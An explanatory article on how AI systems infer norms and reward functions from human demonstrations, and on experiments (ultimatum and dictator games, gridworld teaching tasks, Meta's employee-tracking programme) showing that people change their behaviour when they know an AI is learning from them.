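# Demonstrators who behave differently when they know an AI is learning from them

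## How a machine infers a norm from behaviour, and what changes when people know

Learning from demonstration means training an AI system by letting it observe what people do, instead of writing rules for it. A *demonstration* is a record of someone's behaviour, the *demonstrator* is that person, and the *learner* is the AI system that infers a goal or a social rule from the record. Developers use the method when they can recognise good behaviour but cannot specify it. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeat the stock example that nobody has a ready formula for how well a robot has cleaned a table or scrambled an egg.

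Most of this work assumes that the demonstrator is only doing the task. Someone who knows that an AI is learning from them may also be doing something else, in which case the AI infers its rule from behaviour that its own presence has changed.

This concern now extends beyond the laboratory. In April 2026 Meta told its US employees that software on their work computers would capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots to train its AI models. According to Fortune's *Meta will start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI* (2026), the memo presented this as a way for ordinary staff to improve models that struggled with things like dropdown menus. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that more than 1,800 employees signed a petition against the programme, and that some feared the data would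 help to build their replacements. Meta suspended the programme after an engineer found that people across the company could access the data. Meta has not said whether it trained any model on the data, so outsiders cannot tell whether staff used their menus differently once they knew, though some probably did.

### What people do and what they approve of

A *norm* is a shared rule about what people should do in a given situation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020), these rules need not be written down, and children learn many of them without deliberate teaching. This is partly why learning norms by observation looks promising for machines.

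Psychologists use the word "norm" in two senses. A *descriptive norm* is what people usually do. An *injunctive norm* is what people approve of or think should be done. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (2022), a paper on machine norm learning, gives the example of a child who sees her sister share a toy, which is evidence of the descriptive norm. Their mother's praise is then evidence of the injunctive one.

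What people do can differ greatly from what they think is right (the injunctive norm). In *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) put handbills under the windscreen wipers of cars in a hospital garage with no bins, then watched from hiding to see what 139 returning drivers did with them. The experimenters alternated between a littered and a clean floor every two hours. They found that 41% of drivers dropped the handbill when the floor was littered and 11% did when it was clean. The gap was wider (54% against 6%) when a stranger working for the experimenters had just dropped a handbill in front of the driver. Disapproval of littering, which the researchers took to be strong and widespread, was presumably the same throughout. A learner trained only on the littered floor would have an accurate picture of what people do there but a poor one of what they think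 is right. The drivers did not know they were being watched, so observing people secretly is not enough on its own for a learner to infer the injunctive norm.

### From behaviour to a reward function

Copying the frequencies of people's actions breaks down when circumstances change, because frequencies don't show why people acted as they did. Many methods therefore try to recover a *reward function*, a numerical measure of how good each action or outcome is for the person acting. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour, assuming that the behaviour roughly maximises it. Ng and Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). IRL has since been applied at large scale. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps system with 360 million parameters that learned route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality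 of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

The word "roughly" needs some mathematics, since real people do not choose the best option every time. The usual answer is the *noisy-choice* or *Boltzmann* model, in which the probability of an action rises with the exponential of its value:

$$P(a \mid r) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, r(a'))}$$

Here $r(a)$ is the reward of action $a$, the sum runs over every action open to the person, and $\beta$ measures how reliably they pick the better one. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, and when $\beta$ is large they nearly always take the best option. When actions have later consequences, the action's total value, including future rewards, replaces $r(a)$. Economists have used the same formula since the 1970s and call it the multinomial logit, but they attribute the noise to circumstances that the chooser can see and the observer cannot.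 In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) derive the formula by assuming that a person settles for a good enough option. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls it the standard model.

The formula runs from rewards to behaviour. To go backwards the learner uses Bayes' rule, the rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

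$$P(r \mid a) \propto P(a \mid r)\, P(r)$$

The machine starts with a prior belief $P(r)$ over possible reward functions. When it observes an action, it shifts belief toward the reward functions that made that action likely. With many independent observations, it multiplies the likelihoods together. Ramachandran and Amir introduced this method in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). It yields a range of plausible reward functions instead of a single one.

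One consequence does most of the work below. Divide the probability of one action by that of another, take the logarithm, and everything cancels except the difference in reward:

$$\ln \frac{P(a)}{P(a')} = \beta\,[\,r(a) - r(a')\,]$$

So behaviour reveals differences in value only up to the scale $\beta$. Rawat and Rust stress that many reward functions fit the same behaviour equally well, and that a learner needs outside assumptions to choose among them.

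### The coffee machine

Take an office with a shared coffee machine. (The office and all its numbers are inventions, for illustration.) A worker who has made a coffee either cleans the machine or walks off. Walking off is worth 0. Cleaning costs 1 in time and bother, and brings $w$, the weight that the worker puts on the norm of leaving the machine clean. With $\beta$ set to 1, the noisy-choice model becomes

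$$P(\text{clean}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(w - 1))}$$

and turning it round gives $w = 1 + \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$.

Suppose a sensor on the office coffee machine records that 60% of workers clean it when none of them knows an AI is learning from the data. The odds are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5, and the logarithm of 1.5 is 0.41, so $w = 1.41$. Then the company announces that an AI is learning office norms from the machine, and the share rises to 85%. The odds are now 5.67, the logarithm is 1.73, and $w = 2.73$. The announcement has nearly doubled the learner's estimate of how much the workers care about a clean coffee machine, without changing their values.

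The mistake grows when the learner applies the inferred reward function to a new situation, which is the reason for inferring one. Suppose the company buys a fiddlier machine that takes 2 units of effort to clean. For workers who think no AI is learning, the model predicts that 36% will clean it if $w = 1.41$ and 68% if $w = 2.73$.

More data from workers who know an AI is learning from them makes the learner more certain of a value, 2.73, that doesn't describe anyone's ordinary conduct. Suppose the learner considers only 1.41 and 2.73 and starts by treating them as equally likely. After 20 observations of these workers, 17 of whom clean, Bayes' rule gives odds of about 20 to 1 for 2.73. After 100 observations in the same proportion, the odds are nearly three million to one.

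Checking the fit will not catch this either, because $w = 2.73$ reproduces the 85% exactly. So do other stories. The workers might have $w = 1.41$ and a $\beta$ of about 4.3, meaning that they care no more than before but choose much more carefully. Or $w$ might be 1.41 and cleaning might have become faintly enjoyable, with a cost of −0.33. What actually happened in the example is that knowledge of the AI added something to the value of cleaning. Call it $k$:

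$$P(\text{clean} \mid \text{they know}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(w + k - 1))}$$

With $w = 1.41$, $k$ is 1.33. But the 85% alone determines only the sum, $w + k = 2.73$.

Jeon and colleagues point out that the learner never sees the options a person chose from in a demonstration. It has to assume them, and a wrong assumption can lead it to a wrong inference. The learner in the office assumes a choice between cleaning and walking off. A worker who has read the email is choosing between doing either one on the record, and those are different options with different values. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) makes the broader point that identifying the reward depends on a correct model of the human. The earlier work it reviews, on people who are uncertain or make mistakes, still assumes that the person's way of acting is fixed over time, which is no longer true if an announcement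 comes halfway through the recording.

Watching many people helps an observer tell a norm from a personal liking, but it does not necessarily correct for people behaving differently because they know an AI is learning from them. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019) examines how people tell norms from likings. A stranger in a foreign cafeteria who sees a diner carry a tray to the far end of the room can't be sure whether the diner enjoys returning trays or is following a rule. Desires vary from person to person, while a norm applies to everyone present, so watching several diners is more informative than watching one. In an experiment with 200 Americans, participants thought a tray-return norm less likely after a diner left the tray, and more likely again after an onlooker asked for its return. Across the tray scenario and a littering one,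 models that combined norms with desires had correlations of 0.83 to 0.98 with participants' judgements, compared with 0.38 and 0.46 for models that used norms alone.

Unfortunately, the email also affects everyone present, since all the workers read it and shift their behaviour in the same direction. A learner that treats a shared influence as the sign of a norm will therefore count the announcement's effect as part of the norm, however many workers it watches.

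### Why behaviour changes

Three causes could lie behind a gap like the one between 60% and 85%.

- **Teaching.** Demonstrators choose actions that will make the rule clear to the learner, even where a plainer action would get the job done.
- **Being watched.** Demonstrators comply more because somebody or something is observing them, whatever the observer learns from it; this is the *observer effect*.
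- **Steering.** Demonstrators act so that the learned norm will serve their own interests.

In the office, a worker who is teaching might wipe the steam nozzle twice, slowly, in full view of the sensor. A worker who feels watched cleans because walking off would look bad. A worker who is steering might be someone who always cleans up anyway, is fed up with colleagues who don't, and hopes the AI will nag those colleagues. Steering can also lower the figure, because a worker who dreads the nagging has a reason to leave the machine dirty while the AI is learning.

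Of the reasons demonstrators change their behaviour, IRL researchers have studied teaching most directly. Ho, Littman and colleagues noted in *Showing versus Doing* (2016) that IRL typically assumes people are only doing the task, and gave a separate formula for people who are showing someone how to do it. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues argued that designers should expect users to depart from expert performance in order to communicate better. On that view, a demonstrator who exaggerates is behaving sensibly, and the learner is wrong to take the exaggeration at face value.

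It matters which cause is at work because the same 85% is evidence of different things under each. If the workers are teaching, the figure reflects an exaggerated version of the rule as they understand it. If they feel watched, it mostly reflects what they believe others would approve of. If they are steering, it reflects what they stand to gain. The Meta programme could have prompted all three at once, because a memo invited staff to help the models, software logged their keystrokes, and staff feared being replaced.

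### Three things a developer might want to learn

Treating the 60% as the truth and the 85% as the distortion, as we have so far, is correct only for a developer who wants to know what people do when nobody is watching. For someone deciding whether the office needs to hire a cleaner, for example, the lower figure is the right one.

A developer might instead want to know *what people approve of*. An assistant that answers a new employee's question about whether to clean the machine should presumably give this injunctive norm. Suppose 95% of the staff, asked in private, agree that everyone ought to clean up after themselves (again an invented figure). The cleaning rate among workers who knew about the AI is then closer to the target than the rate among workers who didn't. The comparison is loose, because cleaning and approving of cleaning are different things, but it is enough to show that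 unobserved behaviour isn't always the better data.

Or the developer might want to know *what people want an AI to do*, which need not follow from either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a person whose morning behaviour reveals a desire for coffee, though nobody wants a robot that learns to desire coffee. Their remedy is to have the robot serve the human's reward function without adopting it as its own. In the office kitchen, people walk off because cleaning is a bother, but it is no bother to a robot, so the staff may well want the robot to clean every time, including the staff who never do. They may also want it to keep quiet about who left the machine dirty, and neither the 60% nor the 85% figure measures these preferences.

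"Bias" is the difference between a method's average result and the quantity it is supposed to measure, so the developer has to choose one of these targets before calculating it. The choice also settles much of the argument between *covert observation*, which is learning from people who haven't been told, and *announced teaching*, which is learning from people the developer has told and asked to demonstrate. In the office, the 85% is 25 points too high as a forecast of what workers do when they think no AI is learning and, read loosely, 10 points too low as a measure of approval. For the kitchen robot, there is no figure to compare the 85% with until somebody asks the staff.

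## What people do when told that their choices train an AI

The jump from 60% to 85% in the office kitchen example was made up, but two research teams, one in St. Louis and one in Frankfurt and Lyon, have measured what people do when they know an AI will learn from their choices. Nearly all of this work uses games about dividing money.

In the *ultimatum game*, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money with a responder. They each receive their share if the responder accepts, and nothing otherwise. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, yet responders tend to reject offers of less than about 30% of the total, in effect giving up money to punish a stingy proposer.

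In the *dictator game*, one player chooses how to split money and the other must accept the choice. The recipient can't retaliate, so a dictator who picks the less profitable split is giving money away. Economists use the game to estimate how much people value someone else's payoff.

Both games avoid a difficulty with the coffee machine, where the learner had to guess how burdensome cleaning was for the workers. In the games, the experimenter sets how much players immediately give up by choosing each option, and that amount is the same whether or not they know about the AI.

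### Turning down money

In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) recruited people online to play 24 rounds of the ultimatum game as responders, with $10 to divide in each round. Half of the offers came from an AI and half from another person. Offers ranged from $1 to $6, and the researchers counted anything up to $3 as unfair. Before starting, 110 participants learned that their choices would train an AI, which they would face in a later session with more money at stake. A control group of 103 could also return for a second session but heard nothing about training.

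The people training an AI rejected more of the unfair offers than the controls did, and accepted fair offers about as often. The reported test statistic and group sizes imply a gap on unfair offers of about 0.36 standard deviations, which psychologists conventionally place between small and medium. Participants rejected offers from the AI about as often as offers from people, so annoyance at being short-changed by a machine probably doesn't explain the gap.

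These participants had a selfish reason to reject unfair offers, since an AI that learned that low offers fail might make them better offers next time. The second experiment removed this reason for some participants. In it, 127 people trained an AI that they would meet, 107 trained one that only other participants would meet, and 101 served as controls. Both training groups rejected more unfair offers than the controls, by about 0.62 standard deviations among those who would meet the AI and 0.69 among those who would not. The two training groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.69). With groups of this size, though, the true difference could still be about 0.3 standard deviations in either direction, so the result doesn't establish that they rejected unfair offers at the same rate.

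In the second experiment, the training groups also rejected more $4 offers, which the researchers had classed as fair. The first experiment had shown no such change. The announcement seems to have raised the minimum offer that people considered acceptable, so an AI that learned from these choices without correcting for this would learn a stricter standard of fairness than these people normally apply.

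Rejecting unfair offers cost the participants very little. The experimenters drew one round at random and paid 5% of what the participant had earned in it, so turning down a $3 offer cost 15 cents if that round was drawn and nothing otherwise. If each amount appeared equally often, a person who rejected every unfair offer gave up five cents on average over the whole game. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people accept more unfair offers when the stakes are higher, so it would be risky to assume the effect is as large for demonstrators who lose wages or an hour of their day by setting a good example.

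Participants also didn't know how the AI would learn from them. The researchers note that participants could have imagined an AI learning to maximise its own earnings, to minimise theirs, or to make fair offers. Someone who imagined the first had a tactical reason to reject low offers, because that would make stinginess unprofitable. Someone who imagined an AI collecting examples of fairness could simply label each offer honestly. A rejection could therefore be either a tactic or an honest judgement of fairness. The researchers expect people to adapt once they know the method, for example by becoming more punitive towards an AI that maximises its own reward.

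### The webcam

The 2023 experiments have a more serious problem. Before each offer, participants in the training groups saw a picture of a webcam with the words "Offer used to train AI", and a webcam icon stayed in the corner of the screen while the offer was showing. Controls saw neither. The researchers meant the picture to remind participants that an AI was learning, but a picture of a camera is also a fairly direct way to make people feel watched.

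The groups therefore differed in two respects. The last section used $k$ for whatever knowledge of the AI adds to the value of an action. For the action of rejecting a low offer, $k$ now has at least two parts:

$$k = k_{\text{teach}} + k_{\text{watch}}$$

The difference between the training groups and the controls combines the effect of seeing the webcam with the effect of being told about the AI training. A control group that saw the same webcam with a different caption would have helped to separate the two effects.

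The second experiment has the same problem, because both training groups saw the same webcam and would be expected to have similar rejection rates if the webcam was responsible. Treiman and colleagues took the similar rates as a sign that people want AI to be fair to others even when they have nothing to gain. According to TRIADS, the Washington University institute that funded the work, the results were again very similar in a later version where participants were told that nobody in the study would meet the AI. This counts against the researchers' earlier suggestion that people might train an AI well for others in the hope that others will return the favour. It also counts a little against teaching as an explanation in general, since one might expect people to put less effort into a lesson that benefits nobody they can identify.

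Being observed can lead people to give up money. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), some participants knew that a member of the research team would review their use of an AI adviser. In rounds where the adviser disagreed with their first answer, they followed its advice less often, by 6.9 percentage points from a base of 79%. Their performance suffered, even though their pay depended only on performance. A human reviewer is a much stronger prompt than an icon, so this is only evidence that observation can have this effect.

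However, feeling watched wouldn't obviously make a responder reject more offers. Turning down $2 can look principled, but it can also look petty, especially when it leaves another person with nothing. A desire to teach fairness predicts the direction of the change more clearly than a desire to look good does. Teaching probably accounts for some of the effect, but the 2023 data can't show how much.

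### After the training ends

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reported five experiments with the ultimatum game. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, WashU's own account of the work. People again changed their choices to train the AI to make fair proposals, whether or not they could benefit. The researchers then invited participants to play again and told them that this time their responses would not train an AI. Those who had trained an AI before kept playing as if they were still training one.

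The paper concludes that the new behaviour had become a habit, which may be right, but there are other possible explanations. People might have remembered how they played and wanted to be consistent, or they might not have believed that the training had stopped. Or perhaps setting an example made them think harder about what a fair offer is, and they changed their minds. In that case, what the AI learned about them would have been inaccurate when the game began but accurate by the end.

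The explanation matters for predicting what people will do in new circumstances. In the office example, suppose the company switches off the AI, tells everyone, and 85% of workers still clean the machine (an invented outcome, like the others in that example). The value $w = 2.73$, which was wrong for their ordinary conduct before, now predicts it well. The prediction should also hold when the fiddlier model arrives if the workers have come to care more about a clean machine, but it may not if they are cleaning out of habit, because a new machine can break a habit.

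To measure how much being told that they are training an AI changes people's behaviour, a developer has to record their ordinary behaviour before they hear about the AI. A developer might instead record people after announcing the training and again after announcing that it is over. If the changed behaviour persists, the two recordings will look alike, and the developer will wrongly conclude that the first announcement had no effect.

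For the same reason, a learned norm can pass a test that it should fail. If it is tested against what the same people do later, it may match their behaviour partly because they have shifted towards it. Something similar happened in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), where the AI predicted people's choices instead of learning a norm. Participants could take two boxes, one of which held a guaranteed sum, or take only the other box in the hope that the AI had predicted this and put money in it. In one of the studies, 201 people made this choice five times and saw after each round whether the AI had been right. When the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, its accuracy rose over the rounds because more of them did so. Someone who saw only the accuracy figures could have concluded that the AI had improved.

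### Fairness that costs money twice

In the 2023 experiments, a participant who would meet the AI again stood to gain from teaching it to be fair. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) reversed this incentive. Participants in three experiments still decided whether to accept offers, but now they were training an AI *responder*, which would answer proposals that they or other participants would make in a later session. Someone who expects to be the proposer in that session should want the AI to accept low offers. Accepting $2 out of $10 earns them money now and also teaches the AI to accept $2 later.

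Participants rejected unfair offers anyway. The researchers concluded that people rely more on intuition than on deliberate calculation when they train an AI. The rejections would also be consistent with participants seeing that they could earn a few extra cents and passing that up because they preferred a fair AI.

Kool had already raised a similar doubt about the 2024 experiments. He told WashU that the team hadn't asked participants about their motives, and that people might have fallen back on a natural tendency to reject offers that seem unfair, without thinking about the consequences. That tendency can't fully explain the result, because the controls presumably had it too and rejected less. The announcement must have had some effect of its own. It might, for instance, have strengthened the tendency by drawing more attention to fairness.

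If demonstrators are teaching, a learning algorithm that accounts for this can, at least in principle, infer the lesson they intend. But if they are only reacting more strongly to what already bothers them, there is no intended lesson to infer, and a correction that assumes they are teaching could be too large or too small.

### Who reads the notice

Outside a laboratory, people are rarely reminded before every decision that they are training an AI. They more often learn about it from a consent notice, which they may not read. *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026) reports two experiments closer to this situation. In the first, some participants could choose whether to let their choices in the ultimatum game train an AI for future participants, and whether to read about how that training would work. Most agreed to the training, and most did not read the details. Those who read them rejected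 more unfair offers, while those who agreed without reading behaved much like people who knew nothing about any training. In the second experiment, a detailed notice produced about the same reading times and changes in behaviour as a brief one.

The researchers infer that a notice changes the data only when people engage with it. But participants chose whether to read about how their data would be used, and those who did may also care more about fairness. If so, they would have rejected more unfair offers even without a notice, which could explain some of the gap between readers and non-readers.

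The non-readers knew that their choices would train an AI and didn't change what they did, which makes it less likely that just knowing they are being recorded changes how people behave. But a consent form is a much weaker cue than a camera on the screen before every offer, so the webcam could still have affected people's choices.

For the learner, the result is a mixture. Suppose that 20% of demonstrators read the notice and reject 70% of $2 offers, while the other 80% skip it and reject 50%. Suppose also that everyone would have rejected 50% if there had been no notice. (All these figures are invented.) The pooled rejection rate is

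$$0.2 \times 0.70 + 0.8 \times 0.50 = 0.54$$

A learner that doesn't adjust for the notice gets an estimate 4 points too high. A learner that adjusts as if everybody was affected as strongly as the readers subtracts 20 points and gets 34%, which is 16 points too low. That is four times the original error, so it is worth finding out who read the notice before correcting for it.

### Dictators who knew how the algorithm worked

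*Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022) reports an experiment with pairs of students at Goethe University Frankfurt. One member of each pair, the dictator, made 30 choices between two ways of dividing points worth real money. One option, which the paper calls selfish, never paid the dictator less than the alternative and usually paid more. An algorithm then learned from the 30 choices, predicted what the dictator would pick in a 31st case, and made that choice for them. The researchers paid out one of the 30 choices and the algorithm's choice, so the algorithm's choice counted for as much as all 30 of the dictator's own. All participants knew this before they started.

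There were 161 dictators in five groups. In the baseline group, the algorithm decided only for the dictator's own pair. In some of the other groups, it would also decide for a pair of strangers in a future session. Some of these dictators would later receive half of what the dictator in the future pair got. In one group, there was a 50% chance that they would receive half of the future receiver's payoff instead.

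*Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022) first described a second experiment, which varied how much each person's data counted. In one group, the algorithm learned from the dictator and 99 other people, so each contributed 1% of the data. In another, it learned equally from two dictators and decided for both their pairs. A further group trained an algorithm that decided only for somebody else's pair.

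The table gives the share of selfish choices that Klockmann and colleagues found in both experiments. The last column covers only games in which one option was better for the dictator and the other for the receiver.

| What the dictator's choices trained | Dictators | Selfish choices, all games | Selfish choices, conflicting interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| An algorithm for the dictator's own pair (baseline in both experiments) | 34 | 70% | 66% |
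| The same, plus a future pair | 34 | 71% | 68% |
| The same, plus half of the future dictator's payoff | 30 | 73% | 73% |
| The same, but perhaps half of the future receiver's payoff instead | 31 | 59% | 48% |
| An algorithm for the own pair, which might swap the two payoffs | 32 | 64% | 58% |
| An algorithm with one other trainer (50% of the data) | 34 | 77% | 80% |
| An algorithm with 99 other trainers (1% of the data) | 29 | 79% | 80% |
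| An algorithm for another pair only | 30 | 71% | 69% |

Dictators became clearly less selfish only when they might end up with a share of the receiver's payoff. Selfishness fell from 73% to 59% overall (p < 0.001), and the difference remained significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Telling dictators that their choices would also affect strangers made no detectable difference, and neither did giving them a stake in the future dictator's payoff.

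Part of the change is self-interest, since a dictator who may be paid like a receiver has a reason to look after receivers. The researchers calculated that a dictator who cared only about money would put a weight of 0.1 on the receiver's payoff in this group and zero in the group without the risk. The estimated weight rose by more than that, by 0.16 when the dictator was ahead of the receiver and by 0.29 when behind.

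Those weights deserve a closer look, because they amount to a small reward function. Klockmann and colleagues estimated them from the dictators' choices with the noisy-choice formula, much as an IRL system would. For a dictator who is ahead, the reward of an option is

$$r = (1 - b)\,\pi_D + b\,\pi_R$$

where $\pi_D$ is the dictator's payoff, $\pi_R$ is the receiver's, and $b$ is the weight on the receiver. Such a dictator will give up a point if the receiver gains more than $(1-b)/b$ points. Without the risk, $b$ was 0.343, which gives 1.9 points. With the risk, $b$ was 0.506, which gives just under 1. An AI trained on the first group would learn that people make a sacrifice for others only if it does nearly twice as much good as it costs them. An AI trained on the second would learn that they weigh the other person's money about equally with their own. The two groups came from the same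 student pool and faced the same 30 games, and differed in what they expected to follow from the training.

In the experiment on shared training, dictators became more selfish when their data had less influence on the algorithm. In games with conflicting interests, the share of selfish choices rose from 66% to 80%, and it hardly mattered whether the dictator supplied half of the data or a hundredth. Dictators who trained an algorithm only for another pair behaved like those in the baseline, even though they too could not influence their own payment, so losing that influence does not explain the change well. In the journal version of the paper, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2025) conclude that big data sets weaken people's sense of responsibility and give them an excuse for selfishness.

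The statistical support for this is moderate. After Holm's correction for the three comparisons against the baseline, both increases are still significant in the games with conflicting interests, but neither is across all 30 games. The two experiments also share a baseline of only 34 dictators. If those 34 were unusually generous, the rise in selfishness would look bigger than it is.

### Why the results differ

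The main reason is that the two teams asked different questions. The control group in St. Louis knew nothing about any training, but every dictator in Frankfurt knew, including those in the baseline. Klockmann and colleagues state that they were not investigating the effect of awareness. If knowing about the algorithm made all the dictators more generous, the increase would be present in every row of the table, and comparing the rows would not reveal it. Their finding that telling dictators about a future pair had no effect is therefore not evidence that telling people about training has no effect.

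Treiman and colleagues found that people training an AI for others behaved much like people training one for themselves. Klockmann and colleagues, who studied partly overlapping questions, found the same, with 71% selfish choices in one case and 70% in the other.

The lack of an effect in Frankfurt is also uncertain. With 34 dictators in each group, the data on adding a future pair are compatible with anything from about 7 points fewer selfish choices to about 9 points more. An effect as large as the one in the first St. Louis experiment, 0.36 standard deviations, would be about 6 points here and could easily have gone undetected.

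The roles that people played also differed. A responder offered $2 is the victim of unfairness, and rejecting the offer can both punish the proposer and set an example. A dictator profits from unfairness and has to give up an advantage to set a good example. This difference fits the Frankfurt result fairly well, since dictators changed most when they might become recipients. Perhaps people teach fairness mainly when they can imagine being treated unfairly themselves.

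The 2025 experiments on training an AI responder complicate that idea. Participants who would make the proposals in the next session stood to profit from unfairness later, yet they still rejected unfair offers. People's choices may depend on the position they are in at the time, with future positions having little influence unless they are spelled out. The Frankfurt instructions did spell them out, with a stated probability and a payment attached. No experiment has yet varied present and future roles separately within one game, so this remains a guess.

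Several other differences could have contributed. The Frankfurt participants earned about €13 on average, while the St. Louis bonuses amounted to cents. The Frankfurt participants also knew what the algorithm would do with their choices. They were students, mostly of economics, and studying economics was the only personal characteristic with a clear effect on how often dictators chose selfishly. The St. Louis participants saw a reminder in every round.

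For developers who collect data from thousands of people, the Frankfurt experiment on shared training is the closest match in one respect, because each person in a large data set supplies a tiny part of it. But the experiment had no group that knew nothing about the algorithm, so nobody can say which of the figures in the table is distorted. Sharing the training may make people less generous than usual. It's also possible that sole responsibility for an AI makes them more generous than usual, and sharing it only brings them back to normal. In that case, the 80% would be the better estimate of what people do when no AI is learning.

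### Outside the money games

Evidence from other tasks is thin, but there is a field study of people who hadn't signed up for an experiment. *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) examines whether contributors to the photo-sharing site Unsplash kept creating new works, and which works they created, after their pictures became training data for commercial AI. The business school Esade, where one of the researchers works, presents the findings under the title *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on* and interprets them as a threat to the future supply of varied, high-quality data.

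Photographers can stop contributing, an option that the players in the money games lacked. Uploading a picture is not following a norm, so the comparison with fairness is limited, but people whose everyday behaviour trains an AI can often withdraw too. A worker who dislikes the sensor on the coffee machine can bring a flask, which removes their cups from the data. The recorded cleaning rate then depends on who has left. If most of the people who leave never cleaned, the learner's data will show a higher cleaning rate even though no worker has changed how they treat the machine.

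## How people change a demonstration when they mean to teach

A responder in the ultimatum game can only accept or reject an offer, so a participant who wants to teach an AI about fairness can do little except reject more often. Most behaviour leaves more room for teaching, since people can take a longer route than necessary, slow down at the difficult part, or repeat the whole task. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho and colleagues give the example of a cook who has just handled raw chicken. The cook would wash their hands anyway, but when teaching a beginner, they make sure the beginner sees them do it.

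Someone who cooks just to make dinner is *doing* the task, while someone who cooks to teach a beginner is *showing* it. A person who is showing a task chooses actions partly to influence what the observer believes.

### From doing to showing

The model starts with a person who is only doing the task. The noisy-choice formula gives the probability of each action, and multiplying these probabilities along a route gives the probability of the whole path $j$ under a reward function $R$:

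$$P_{\text{do}}(j \mid R) = \prod_t P(a_t \mid s_t, R)$$

Here $s_t$ is the person's situation at step $t$ and $a_t$ is what they do there.

Next comes an observer who sees the path. This observer is a *literal learner*, which means that it assumes the demonstrator is only doing the task. It uses Bayes' rule to work out which reward function the path points to:

$$P_{\text{obs}}(R \mid j) = \frac{P_{\text{do}}(j \mid R)\,P(R)}{\sum_{R'} P_{\text{do}}(j \mid R')\,P(R')}$$

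Ho and colleagues give every candidate the same prior probability, so $P(R)$ cancels out.

The teacher already knows the right $R$. For each path, the teacher predicts how strongly a literal learner would believe in $R$ after seeing it, and favours the paths that would be most convincing:

$$P_{\text{show}}(j \mid R) = \frac{P_{\text{obs}}(R \mid j)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{j'} P_{\text{obs}}(R \mid j')^{\alpha}}$$

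The exponent $\alpha$ measures how strongly the teacher favors more convincing paths. At $\alpha = 0$ the teacher picks paths at random, at $\alpha = 1$ they pick each path in proportion to the belief it would produce, and when $\alpha$ is very large they nearly always pick the most convincing one.

The idea comes from earlier work on teaching concepts by example. Suppose someone wants to teach "even numbers" with three examples. A random draw is equally likely to produce {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202}, but a beginner who saw the first set would probably think the concept was "the number 2". Good examples must fit the concept and rule out the alternatives, so teachers choose them based on what they think the learner might wrongly believe.

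### Keeping off the grass

Suppose that the rule in a park is "keep off the grass", and that the learner is considering only one other possibility, which is that there is no rule. Visitors can walk across the grass, beside it, or round it by a wide detour. The table gives the probability of each route for people who are only trying to get somewhere, and then what follows from the model with equal priors and $\alpha = 1$. (The park and its numbers are inventions, for illustration.)

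| Route | Doing, with the rule | Doing, without it | Learner's belief in the rule | Showing the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the grass | 5% | 60% | 8% | 5% |
| Beside the grass | 80% | 38% | 68% | 41% |
| Wide detour | 15% | 2% | 88% | 54% |

An observer who sees someone take the detour believes there is a rule with probability 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.02), or 0.88. Few people take the detour with or without the rule, but they are 7.5 times as likely to take it if there is one. Walking beside the grass is only about twice as likely with the rule, because plenty of people would walk there anyway. The last column is each belief divided by the sum of all three, which is 1.64. People take the detour 15% of the time when they are doing and 54% of the time when they are showing.

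Teaching helps the learner infer the rule but makes it worse at predicting where people normally go. After a single walk by someone who is only doing the task, the literal learner's belief in the rule averages 68%. After a single walk by a teacher, it averages 76%. But a learner that used the teachers' walks to predict people's normal routes would expect most people to take the detour.

### Routes, loops and coloured tiles

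Ho and colleagues tested the model in two experiments, each with 60 people recruited online. In the first, participants moved around a grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. Others earned a bonus based on how well a partner did after seeing their moves, and were asked on screen each round to show the partner where the reward was.

Participants who were showing the goal approached two of the goals from the more revealing side on 1.82 of every 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for those who were just doing the task (p < 0.001), even though reaching a goal already reveals where it is and the route should hardly have mattered. The model predicted no difference for the third goal, but participants who were showing it swerved more on the way there. The researchers suggest that these participants may have swerved to signal that they were now heading straight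 for the goal. If so, the model leaves out some of the ways people teach.

The second experiment was closer to learning a rule. White tiles were always safe, but orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or lose participants 2 points. This gave eight possible rules, and participants knew which one applied. Those in the showing group also knew that another person would watch their moves and apply what they had learned to a different grid. The points that person earned would count towards the participant's bonus.

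The doing group took efficient routes to the goal. The showing group walked on a greater variety of safe colours, and stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available. They also returned to places they had already been, 1.38 times on average compared with 0.10 in the doing group. Some participants took routes of more than 25 steps, so a few people may account for much of that average. Participants lost no points for extra steps on safe tiles, and the two groups won about the same amount. The experiment therefore shows that people exaggerate when the only drawback is the extra time it takes.

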